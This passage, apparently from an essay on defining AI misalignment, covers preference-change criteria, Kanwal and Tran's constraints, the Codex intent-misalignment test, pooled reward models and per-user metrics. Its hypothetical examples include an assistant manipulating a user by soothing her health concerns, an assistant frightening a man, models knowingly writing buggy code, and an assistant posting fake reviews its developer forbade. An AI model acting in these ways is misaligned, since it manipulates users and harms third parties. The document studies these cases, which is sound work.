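| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The cook self and the teacher self disagree about which career is best, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all three selves prefer either career to staying stuck, which makes both careers unambiguously desirable, and ParetoUD excludes inaction.

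Inaction always passes ParetoUD's desirability test, but ParetoUD selects it only when no permitted policy improves on it. Kanwal and Tran confuse these two conditions when they object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD and that the rule would therefore often recommend doing nothing. In Taylor's case, two permitted policies improve on inaction, so ParetoUD does not select it.

Their prediction about practice is more convincing, because an objection from any cognitive state that some policy could produce is enough to rule a policy out. Suppose an AI maths tutor could bully a pupil until she hated maths and wanted no lessons. Because she could reach that state, the reward function she would have in it counts against ordinary, friendly lessons too, even if the tutor never bullies anyone. So the more ways a system could harm people, the less it is allowed to help them. A designer could avoid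 this by counting only the states that a person would pass through with the proposed policy or without the system. That would be closer to Pettigrew's before-and-after test, though Natural Bob would still have a veto.

ParetoUD also permits the system to make Taylor either a cook or a teacher, and gives no reason for choosing one over the other. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for sharing gains fairly between people might help. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a good assistant faced with a hard choice would help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. That seems better than picking a career at random and persuading Taylor to pursue it.

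The rule can also permit unpleasant methods. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Frightening him is optimal under ParetoUD, since each of his possible selves prefers this result to the one he would get without the system. Carroll and colleagues say this verdict is hard to assess. Many people would want to know whether the system could have reminded him to drink instead.

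### What it means to do nothing

Doing nothing is fairly easy to define for a system that nobody has switched on yet. It is harder to define for an assistant that Alice has used every day for two years, because doing nothing could mean that she never had the assistant, that the assistant stops working today, or that the assistant carries on as before.

Suppose Alice would eat fast food once a week if she had never had the assistant. She now eats it five times a week. If the assistant disappeared tomorrow, she would eat it six times a week, because she has got out of the habit of cooking. An update to the assistant that reduced this to four would be better for her than removing the assistant or leaving it unchanged, but she would still be worse off than if she had never had it.

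Using "stops working today" as the baseline also favours systems that make people dependent. The worse Alice would cope without her assistant, the more easily it passes a test that compares her life with and without it. Using "never had it" as the baseline avoids this problem, but that baseline gets harder to estimate every year and becomes a strange comparison once everyone Alice knows has an assistant.

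Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues report that these researchers most often compare an algorithm's feed with one that shows the newest posts first, though some have used random recommendations, a different recommender or no platform at all. In their own clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

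Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing the pupil's development with how the pupil would have developed under a human tutor. This allows for education but changes what "influence" means, since an AI tutor with the same effect as a human one would count as having no influence. Someone then has to decide what sort of human tutor to use for the comparison.

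Even a well-defined baseline can be a poor standard if the person is already on a harmful path. Suppose that, whatever the system does, Bob's friends will permanently turn him into a conspiracy theorist after one step. Under natural shifts reward, the system waits one step and then shows him conspiracy content at every step, because the influenced Bob would want it. Constrained real-time reward leads to the same behavior and also forbids the system from helping Bob resist his friends. ParetoUD still forbids showing the content, because natural Bob can veto it. But the influenced Bob can also veto helping him resist his friends, if he would object to that help.

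Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination. They think intervention may be necessary in such cases to preserve the person's agency. That seems right about addiction, but it requires the designer to judge that the existing path is harmful, and the baseline was meant to avoid such judgements.

### Legitimate value change

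Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values really can change, and that some changes are legitimate and others are not. AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes and avoid preventing legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against the *Overcooked* robot, which blocked its partner from the onions, stopping a harmless new taste from developing.

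Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change in someone's values by the process that produced it, not by the values that result. For example, a man suspects he has missed something in jazz and listens attentively for weeks until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, and there is nothing wrong with liking jazz, so any objection must be to how the woman acquired it. Ammann proposes, as a starting point, that legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

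Charlie's therapy does well by this standard. He chose it, he knows what the exercises are for, and he can skip any of them. Alice never chose to have her worries soothed and may not have noticed it happening. She could have switched the assistant off at any time, but the soothing took away her reason to do so, so the formal power to stop isn't enough.

Someone might develop a passion for jazz because an algorithm kept recommending videos about it. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to change either, and the company's commercial interests helped determine what they saw. Ammann accepts that self-direction alone doesn't settle whether such influence is acceptable.

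The two parts of the standard can also conflict. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food, she was directing her own development by giving up some of her power to change course. If the assistant gives in when she asks for a burger, it restores that power but defeats her plan. Ammann's standard doesn't determine which matters more.

### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a more detailed account of changes that people work towards. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) considers people who begin a pursuit before they can fully grasp its value, such as someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. Her later book *Aspiration* calls this aspiration and describes it as a rational way of coming to care about something new.

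In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) names two of the book's music students Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but would reject any shortcut that didn't bring her closer to appreciating music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, so she promises herself chocolate for listening a bit longer. Callard thinks Jane acts on a special kind of reason, called *proleptic*, which combines what appeals to her now with the values of the person she is trying to become.

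This account allows an assistant to influence a person quite a lot. If Diana wants to learn to enjoy exercise, her AI trainer can nudge her or offer small rewards even when she would rather stay on the couch, as long as this serves her aim. The trainer can also check whether it does. Jane would refuse a pill that raised her grade but left her indifferent to music, and Diana might similarly refuse a trick that got her to the gym but made her hate exercise.

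Charlie is an aspirant if he already suspects there is a better way to think and is trying to learn it. Alice was trying to care about her health, and the assistant worked against her. She never tried to become someone who didn't care, so her change wasn't aspiration, however content she is now.

Aspiration doesn't cover all good influence, though. A child who dreads swimming lessons isn't aspiring to anything, and people often come to love a town or a neighbour without trying to. Aspiration doesn't exclude all bad influence either. A cult could persuade a recruit that she only partly grasps its leader's greatness, and she might work very hard to understand it better.

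Katsafanas doubts that proleptic reasons are necessary. He once hated running but liked being outdoors and clearing his head, so he kept at it. Running became easier, he noticed new things to enjoy, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. Ordinary reasons explain each stage. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants seem to have no desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it.

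This dispute affects how to write the target. Callard holds that nobody can derive an aspirant's reasons by extrapolating from their current desires. If she is right, a system that knows only Jane's present reward function will miss the best reason for helping her. If Katsafanas is right, Jane's present desires are enough to justify the help, and the system doesn't have to rely on what she will think later. His account seems sufficient for most of what an assistant would do. For example, Jane can say now that she wants to understand what music lovers hear, and an assistant can act on that.

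Thomason, reviewing Callard's *Aspiration*, emphasises Callard's point that large changes are usually gradual. Prospective parents imagine having children, spend time with other people's and try to learn what it is like, and the decision is only part of this longer process. This suggests that an assistant could check repeatedly whether the person still wants to continue, instead of asking for consent once at the start. But if the assistant is changing the person, each answer is weaker evidence than the one before.

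### Adaptive preferences

People can also stop wanting things because they think they can't have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined such *adaptive preferences* using the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox's change, which happens to him without his choosing it, with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible.

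The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people living in deprivation, who may say they are satisfied because they have learned not to hope for more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that someone who adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment need not become better informed or more rational. Asking what they would want if they knew more may therefore not correct for the change.

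One way to check for an adaptive preference is to ask whether it would change if the missing option became available. If Alice would go back to caring about her diet as soon as healthy food became easy to get, she was probably content with burgers only because healthy food was hard to get. The assistant's influence is particularly suspect because the assistant controls what she sees. By suggesting fewer good recipes, it could make healthy eating seem unrealistic without arguing for fast food.

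Charlie may also stop wanting something he can't have, such as the approval of everyone he meets. Good therapy often helps people do this, but there he considers the wish openly and decides it isn't worth keeping, which is closer to the deliberate training that Elster described. The philosopher Donald Bruckner drew a similar distinction in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that adaptive preferences can be rational if the person endorses them.

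Endorsement alone won't identify the bad cases, because Alice endorses her new preferences after being soothed, and many people who have adapted to oppression endorse theirs. Nussbaum's answer was a list of things every person should be able to do and be, whatever they have learned to settle for. A designer who uses such a list can say what is wrong with Alice's situation, but only by applying a standard that Alice might reject.

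### Kanwal and Tran's five constraints

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran combine limits on the process with limits on the result. Their system tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. They call these constraints *meta-preferences*, though the term usually means preferences about which preferences to have or how one's preferences may change.

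*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. If D_coh measures this conflict at each step, the constraint is

Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε_coh

where xₜ is the state of the world, bₜ the person's beliefs, γ a discount factor of at most 1 and ε_coh the total conflict allowed. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works longer and longer hours to support a family until the job starts to harm family life. Cutting back would restore coherence. But so would caring less about the family. Soothing Alice also makes her more coherent, because she no longer has a concern for her health that conflicts with her appetite. Charlie's therapy may do worse for a while, since he has to question habits of thought that he still finds natural.

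*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person's dissatisfaction with the whole trajectory, judged from their cognitive state at the end, stay below a limit:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

This takes the same standpoint as final reward and has a similar weakness. Alice's case passes because she ends up satisfied. Endorsement is only a constraint here, so the system gains nothing by making her approval stronger than necessary. But if the plan it would otherwise choose would leave her dissatisfied, it can meet the constraint by changing her until she approves.

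*Bounded influence* limits how far a policy π moves the person's preferences away from a baseline π₀. Kanwal and Tran define the gap at step t as

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] )

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of all the gaps must not exceed an influence budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max.

Suppose θ is the weight Alice gives to her health, from 0 to 1, and that it would stay at 0.5 without the assistant. Let d be the ordinary difference, B = 1 and δ_max = 0.3. Over weeks 0 to 5, some possible plans have these effects:

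| Plan | Gap in each week | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe her steadily | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.5 | Fails both limits |
| Encourage her steadily | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.5 | Fails both limits |
| Soothe her for two weeks, with lasting effect | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | Passes |
| Soothe her abruptly just before week 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | Passes |
| Toss a coin, then push her to 0 or to 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Passes |

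The first two plans get the same result because distance measures only the size of a change, not its direction. Kanwal and Tran say they are especially concerned about influence that leaves people worse off, but their formula does not distinguish soothing from encouragement. A budget tight enough to protect Alice could therefore also rule out Charlie's therapy.

The third plan would fail if it ran for another week, since the sum would rise to 1.1. Any lasting change eventually uses up the whole budget, even if the system does nothing more. A passing enthusiasm uses less of the budget than a lesson the person remembers, and changing someone late uses less than changing them early.

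Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the total distance from the baseline at step t. The fourth plan passes even though it moves Alice by 0.3 in one week, while steady soothing fails even though it moves her by only 0.1 a week. To limit speed, a designer would have to bound the change in Δ(t) from one week to the next.

The formula measures no influence from the coin toss because it compares average preferences. The plan makes Alice stop caring about her health half the time and care about nothing else the other half, so the average stays at 0.5. Comparing the whole distribution of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would detect this influence.

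*Epistemic integrity* applies to factual beliefs that affect what a person wants. The expected error ℰ in each such belief must not grow from one step to the next:

E[ ℰ(bₜ₊₁) ] ≤ ℰ(bₜ)

Kanwal and Tran base this partly on their earlier research, which found that students' preferences about education changed when someone corrected their mistaken theories of learning. The constraint prevents a system from converting Bob with false stories. It would also stop the assistant from telling Alice that burgers are good for her heart, but would still let it dwell on true and comforting facts, such as how little harm a single burger does.

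This formula has no baseline, so it counts errors that the system didn't cause. If Bob's friends tell him new falsehoods every day and the system can't fully correct them, no policy is admissible. The constraint may also be too strict for teaching, where a simplified explanation can give pupils a false belief for a year or two before they learn better.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep more of the person's options open as it becomes less sure what they want. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly an agent's actions affect which future states it reaches. Kanwal and Tran add that people should also remain able to revise their beliefs and preferences. They give no formula for this constraint, but it may be the one that explains why soothing Alice is wrong. Poor health will limit what she can do later, and she is less likely to reconsider because she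 has lost interest in the subject.

Kanwal and Tran say that their framework is unfinished. They do not specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure incoherence, dissatisfaction, distance and factual error, which baseline to use, or the values of ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max. They describe these as modelling decisions that depend partly on moral commitments. With B = 2 and δ_max = 0.5, for example, steady soothing would satisfy the influence constraint.

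The paper also doesn't show that any policy can satisfy all the constraints at once. ParetoUD always permits inaction, but inaction can violate these constraints. If Alice is badly torn between her appetite and her health, an assistant that does nothing may leave her with more conflict than ε_coh allows, while one that resolves the conflict may exceed the influence budget. A designer would then have to loosen one of the limits, and the paper doesn't rank them.

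Kanwal and Tran propose that requirements should increase with a system's influence, so that simpler models of preferences would be adequate for a system whose effects are small and temporary. But developers can't tell whether an assistant belongs in this category unless they estimate how its users would have developed without it, which already requires a baseline and some way to measure how far users differ from it.

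## Defining misalignment separately for each user

An assistant that serves both Alice and her neighbour Ben faces the same kind of conflict as the one between natural Bob and influenced Bob, who are the same person at different times. Alice asked the assistant to refuse fast food, but Ben wants burgers without comment.

When the target is "what this user wants", misalignment is a relation between a system, a person and a task. The task matters because the assistant could order Ben's lunch exactly as he likes and still accept meetings he wanted to decline. This definition specifies whose evaluation counts but not at what time, so it still needs a rule for choosing between Alice's earlier and later wishes. It also leaves out the limits that developers and third parties place on what any user can ask for.

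### A test based on what the system can do

A system may fail a user because it can't do any better or because it doesn't know what the user wants. Christiano would call the assistant that buys apples for a lover of oranges mistaken, not misaligned. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models for writing programs, turns this distinction into a test. A model counts as intent misaligned when it gives B to someone who would rather have A, even though it is capable of both

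- outputting A, and
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" covers abilities that the model doesn't normally show. A model counts as capable if someone can bring out the ability by rewording the prompt, by training the model further on far less data than it originally learned from, or by editing its internals, as long as this draws on something already in the model. It also counts as capable if it can do some other task that requires the ability.

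The Codex researchers applied the test to 158 programming problems. Before each problem, the prompt showed three solved examples, which were either all correct or all subtly wrong, for example by counting one step too many. The models wrote buggier code after the buggy examples, even when instructed to write correct code. Their results after the correct examples showed that they could do better. The researchers assumed that a little extra training would teach the models to recognise the instruction, and concluded that the models were misaligned.

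The buggy examples might instead have confused the models so much that they could no longer write good code. The researchers thought this unlikely, because the models had learned from public code with many similar bugs.

Under this test, refusing Ben is misalignment if he has told the assistant what he wants, because the assistant can order burgers and can tell him apart from Alice. If both had just opened accounts and typed "order me a burger", the assistant couldn't tell them apart, and refusing Ben would be a mistake rather than misalignment. But an assistant that can ask questions could find out what each of them wants. It seems right to count that ability, since otherwise a system could avoid ever being misaligned by never learning what its users want.

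### Objections to the test

According to a footnote, the definition has "various problems and subtleties". Beth Barnes, one of the researchers behind it, repeated the definition in *Call for research on evaluating alignment* (2021), a post inviting others to measure misalignment in existing models. Two of the problems came up in the discussion that followed.

One commenter asked what A and B stand for. If they are particular outputs, such as two long programs, the test applies only when the model can produce the exact program the user prefers and can recognise that the user wants it, which would rarely be the case. If A and B are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code", the user prefers A only when everything else is equal, and may also want the code to be short, clear and free of profanity. A model that does badly on one of these properties isn't necessarily misaligned. To show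 misalignment, someone would have to show that the model could have done better overall and that it understood how the user weighs the properties against each other.

A reply accepted that the test needs this condition. It said that A would ideally be the best answer according to the user and B would be every worse answer, although narrower categories are easier to study. With these ideal categories, nearly every answer is a B, because a capable model could almost always have given a slightly better one, so the test would find misalignment nearly everywhere. Measuring how much worse the answer was for that user than the best one would be more useful.

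The other problem arises when an ability is inferred from a different task. Suppose an assistant is good at timing restaurant offers for Ben, which seems to require knowing that he isn't on a diet. An outsider who sees only inputs and outputs can't establish that the assistant knows this. At most, they can show that it has some information from which the fact follows, and the assistant may be unable to separate the fact from the rest of that information. Barnes agreed that the test needs assumptions about what happens inside the model. She suggested treating a fact as known if the model would probably arrive at it with a little more thought or learning. She added that a model might use a fact in its plans without being able to report it, much as people have subconscious knowledge.

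A model may have an ability even if nobody manages to bring it out. The Codex researchers offered their conditions only as sufficient for misalignment. The test can show that a system is misaligned with Ben, but not that it is aligned with him.

### What happens when developers pool their users

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study how that single model handles disagreements. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers.

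The standard method gives each option a single score u(a) and assumes that people choose a over b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here N is the number of options and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a model that can give any option any score.

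Suppose an assistant can respond to a request for a burger in three ways. It can order the burger without comment (A), order it and mention something healthier (B), or refuse (C). Of its users, 60% are like Ben and rank A over B over C. The other 40% rank B over C over A, because they would rather be refused than get no reminder at all. The shares of comparisons that each option wins are:

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
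|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: order without comment | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: order with a comment | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: refuse | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Dividing by N doesn't change the order, so B wins, although most users put A first. A would also win a head-to-head vote against either of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to pick such a winner among the known failures of Borda count. Whether choosing B is a failure here is debatable. A is the last choice of 40% of users and B is nobody's last choice, so B is a reasonable compromise if everyone has to get the same response. But Ben now gets dietary advice with every burger, although nobody at the company decided that he should.

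The result also depends on which options the raters compared. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. Including refusals in the comparisons therefore changes whether Ben has to read the comment, even though refusing would not win.

Users can exploit this. If everyone like Ben pretends to prefer C to B, A still scores 1.2, but B falls to 0.8 and C rises to 1.0, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. If they do, even a developer who wants to satisfy most users no longer has reliable evidence of what those users want.

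Pooling can do more harm when a minority cares a great deal. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from families with high incomes. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of students lose 1 from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Taking the average also assumes that one student's 10 means the same as another's, the assumption that caused trouble with the two Bobs.

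Their theorem also applies to one person whose answers vary with mood. If a developer pools the answers Alice gives when worried with those she gives when soothed, the reward model ranks her options by a Borda count over her moods.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose detecting hidden context by learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in scores when they used only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with the two combined. A drop like this is a sign that one target may be standing in for several, but it doesn't show the developer which users want what.

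### Measuring misalignment across a population

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, also treat misalignment as relative, but they assign a number to a whole group of people and AI systems. They call each member an agent and each subject of possible conflict a problem area. In one problem area, the misalignment of n agents is the probability that two of them, picked at random, have incompatible goals:

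M = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ c(gᵢ, gⱼ)

The sum runs over every pair of agents i and j. The term c(gᵢ, gⱼ) is the probability that their goals conflict, from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for mutually exclusive goals. Each agent has at most one goal per problem area, and an agent without a goal in an area does not conflict with anyone there.

Suppose the agents are Alice, Ben, another user called Maya, and the assistant, and the problem area is "fast-food orders". Alice wants such orders refused, and the assistant's goal is also to refuse them, while Ben and Maya want them to go through. Four of the six pairs of agents conflict, so M = 4/6, or about 0.67.

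For k mutually exclusive goals, Kierans and colleagues give the maximum as (k − 1)/k, which would be 0.5 for the two goals here. An evenly divided population approaches this value as it grows. Small groups can exceed it because nobody is paired with themselves.

To find out how much the assistant contributes, one can change its goal and leave the people as they are:

| The assistant's goal | Conflicting pairs | M |
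|---|---|---|
| Refuse all fast food | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Order whatever anyone asks for | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Do what each user wants for themselves | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the assistant has no conflict with anyone. The remaining 0.33 comes from Alice's disagreements with Ben and Maya, so the group's score shouldn't be read as a score for the assistant. A judge assessing the assistant should count only the pairs that include it, which gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

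Even whether Alice and Ben disagree depends on how someone defines the problem area. Ben probably doesn't care what Alice eats. If "Alice's meals" and "Ben's meals" are separate areas, each person has a goal only in their own area, and the conflict disappears. It would return if they shared a kitchen or a food budget.

Kierans and colleagues also account for agents caring about some areas more than others. They multiply each pair's conflict by √(wᵢwⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the area's importance to each of the two agents on a scale from 0 to 1, and then take the mean over all areas. If Ben's weight is 0.25 and everyone else's is 1, each of his two conflicts in the first row counts as 0.5, and M falls from 0.67 to (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/6 = 0.5. Adding a second area in which everyone agrees would halve that to 0.25, even though the disagreement about lunch would be unchanged. Scores are therefore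 comparable only between groups assessed on the same list of areas.

### How well reward models learn individual preferences

An assistant has to know what each user wants before it can do it. Developers have tried to learn this with personalised reward models, which score how well an answer suits a particular user. These models are usually judged by how often they pick the answer the user preferred out of two, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

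*PerSPL* (2026) explains that a personalised model has to rely heavily on the few comparisons each user provides, whereas a pooled model can learn from everyone's. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a test from the choices of 854 real chatbot users, often with only 5 to 15 comparisons per user to learn from. They kept the questions on which people seemed most likely to differ. Three existing personalised methods scored between 54% and 61%. In their own method, a language model guesses why a user made each choice, keeps the guesses that help predict the same user's other choices, and writes a short description of the person. Using only prompts built this way, the method reached at most 62% on one set of users and 58% on the other.

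Ryan and colleagues point out that a person's choice doesn't show why they made it. If Ben prefers one of two answers about lunch, he may like the restaurant it suggests, or he may like that the answer is shorter.

A model can score higher without knowing more about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired answers that met a user's particular requirements with answers that deliberately ignored them. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the answer that met the requirements up to 76% of the time with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy for general reward models. Having another model first turn those questions into a list of likely requirements helped.

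*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked this more directly by giving reward models a user's past choices and then swapping the labels, so that every chosen answer appeared as rejected and the reverse. The swapped record describes someone with the opposite tastes, yet on average about 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Removing the past conversations lowered accuracy in training, so the models were using them, but their predictions depended little on which answer the user had liked. This matters for the Codex test because a system that responds the same way to opposite users isn't distinguishing between them, whether or not it could. Wang and colleagues' own method, which adjusts some of the model's parameters to each user's choices, changed 78% of its predictions after the swap and scored 61% to 75%, but on simulated users, whose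 preferences are probably tidier than those of real people.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt that modelling users individually helps. It splits each user's reward into a part shared by everyone and a part specific to that user, and tests the model on two large collections of real people's choices. The shared part improved on a general reward model by about three percentage points. Adding the individual part made no reliable difference, even for people with more than 200 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, it lowered accuracy by about one point.

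The same method worked when Eldagla and colleagues tested it on invented users who were given strong individual preferences. Predictions based on a user's own learned preferences were 40 points more accurate than predictions based on someone else's. The method can therefore find large differences, but it may miss weaker ones or ones that take another form. The real people in these collections may have mostly wanted the same things from a chatbot, or their differences may have affected too few of their choices for the method to learn them.

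Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the software released with LoRe, a personalised method from 2025. The software formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen one from stray brackets and quotation marks. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

An assistant can learn from notes on what its users say as well as from comparisons, but those notes can be wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model extract lasting facts about users from real conversations and asked people to check them. Among the doubtful facts, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Another 16% confused the task with the person. For instance, after a request for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded the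 applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own. An assistant could similarly decide that Ben is on a diet because he once ordered a salad for a guest.

Models also used too many of the facts they were given. Human judges considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given request, while the models classed 40% to 60% as relevant. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied only the facts that most judges considered relevant, the judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. These judges were not the users themselves, and Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user should decide. Some of the errors are easy to reduce. In a small trial, having a second model flag unsupported facts for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

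Most of the reward models in these studies are small, and larger assistants may perform better. But several of the problems come from limited evidence rather than from the model. Even a very intelligent assistant couldn't tell from one salad whether Ben wants to lose weight, so it would do better to ask him.

### Average, worst-user and per-user measures

A developer still has to decide which version of the assistant to release, so it needs a way to combine the results for different users. Suppose that users like Ben score responses A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, while the others score B at 10, C at 6 and A at 0. A personalised assistant tries to give each user their favourite response, but when it misjudges someone, it gives them the other group's favourite.

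| Assistant | Average score | Worst-off user | Users who get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6.0 | 0 | 60% |
| Always B | 7.6 | 6 | 40% |
| Personalised, right about 60% of each group | 7.4 | 0 | 60% |
| Personalised, right about 75% of each group | 8.4 | 0 | 75% |
| Personalised, always right | 10.0 | 10 | 100% |

Giving everyone B has a higher average than personalising unless the assistant is right about more than 62.5% of users. The accuracies above are for choosing between two answers, which is slightly different from working out which group a user belongs to. Still, they suggest that a good compromise may serve users better than personalising based on unreliable guesses.

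Rating assistants by the score of their worst-off user puts B above any personalised assistant that makes mistakes about users who want a reminder. This measure protects people like the students who need the Pell Grant, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever is hardest to please. If one user scores every response at 0, all five assistants get the same rating.

The average and the worst-user score are meaningful only if different people's numbers are comparable. The share of users who get their first choice depends only on each person's own ranking, and it fits the idea that misalignment is relative to a user. But it counts a small disappointment the same as a disaster. Always giving B fails 60% of users by this measure, even though the only effect on them is an unwanted comment.

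A judge who defines misalignment separately for each user should keep each user's result as well as the total. For each user the system fails, the judge needs to know how much worse the response was than one the system could have given, and whether the system could have found out what the user wanted. An average would hide the harm if a system targeted a few vulnerable users and treated everyone else well. Individual results also let the judge distinguish between two assistants that each fail a quarter of their users, one because it guessed wrong about what they wanted and the other because it knew and did something else. By the Codex test, only the second is clearly misaligned with the users it fails.

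## When the user's goal is not the only standard

An assistant can give every user what they want and still harm someone who isn't a user. Suppose a restaurant sends Ben a cold burger. He tells his assistant to open twenty accounts on a review site and use them to accuse the restaurant of food poisoning, and the assistant does it well. If Ben's wishes are the only standard, the assistant did nothing wrong.

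Requests like this matter more now that assistants act as well as talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents, Dots and Muse, that carry out tasks for users. Companies have rules against campaigns like Ben's. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) combines the company's bans on political and commercial deception, including fake accounts and posts, into one section. Anthropic had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use its Claude models to run networks of fake accounts. Ben has clearly broken a rule of this kind, but it is less clear what to call the assistant that helped him.

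### Misaligned, misused or both

The simplest answer is that Ben misused a system that worked. It tried to do what he wanted, which is all that intent alignment requires. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that a completely aligned AI by definition tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is".

This answer separates two problems that need different remedies. If the assistant had misunderstood Ben and posted the reviews by accident, its developer could train it to understand him better. But the assistant did understand him, so such training would not help the restaurant and might make the next fake review more convincing.

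OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The October 2025 version listed misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions as separate risks (OpenAI, 2025). "Misaligned goals" included misunderstandings, such as deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop, which Christiano would call a mistake. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with its October 2026 successor. He reports that the new list has one category for failures that originate with the model, one for manipulation by third parties and one for harmful instructions from users or developers. He would have kept misaligned goals separate from execution errors. Ben's request, though, belongs under harmful instructions in both versions.

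The assistant can be called misaligned because Ben isn't the only person with intentions for it. Google DeepMind's definition uses the developers' intent. If the developers trained the assistant to refuse such requests, and it knowingly posted false reviews because Ben described the job as a creative writing exercise, it is misaligned by that definition even if Ben is pleased.

The standard can also come from a wider group than the developers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe alignment as a match between a system's goals and those of some group, which could be its designers, its users or everyone. If the group leaves out the restaurant's owner, a system can be perfectly aligned while it ruins her. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, no one's claims are left out, so alignment no longer implies a risk of misuse. But this works only if the system weighs all the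 members' goals together. Ben belongs to the group too, and a system that did whatever any one member asked would still post his reviews. Weighing everyone's goals requires some way to settle conflicts, and the result depends heavily on the method, as it does when pooling users' preferences.

The two labels are compatible, because "misused" describes what Ben did and "misaligned" describes how the assistant's conduct compares with someone's standard:

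| What happened | By Ben's standard | By the developer's standard | By the owner's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer forbade fake reviews and the assistant posted them | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
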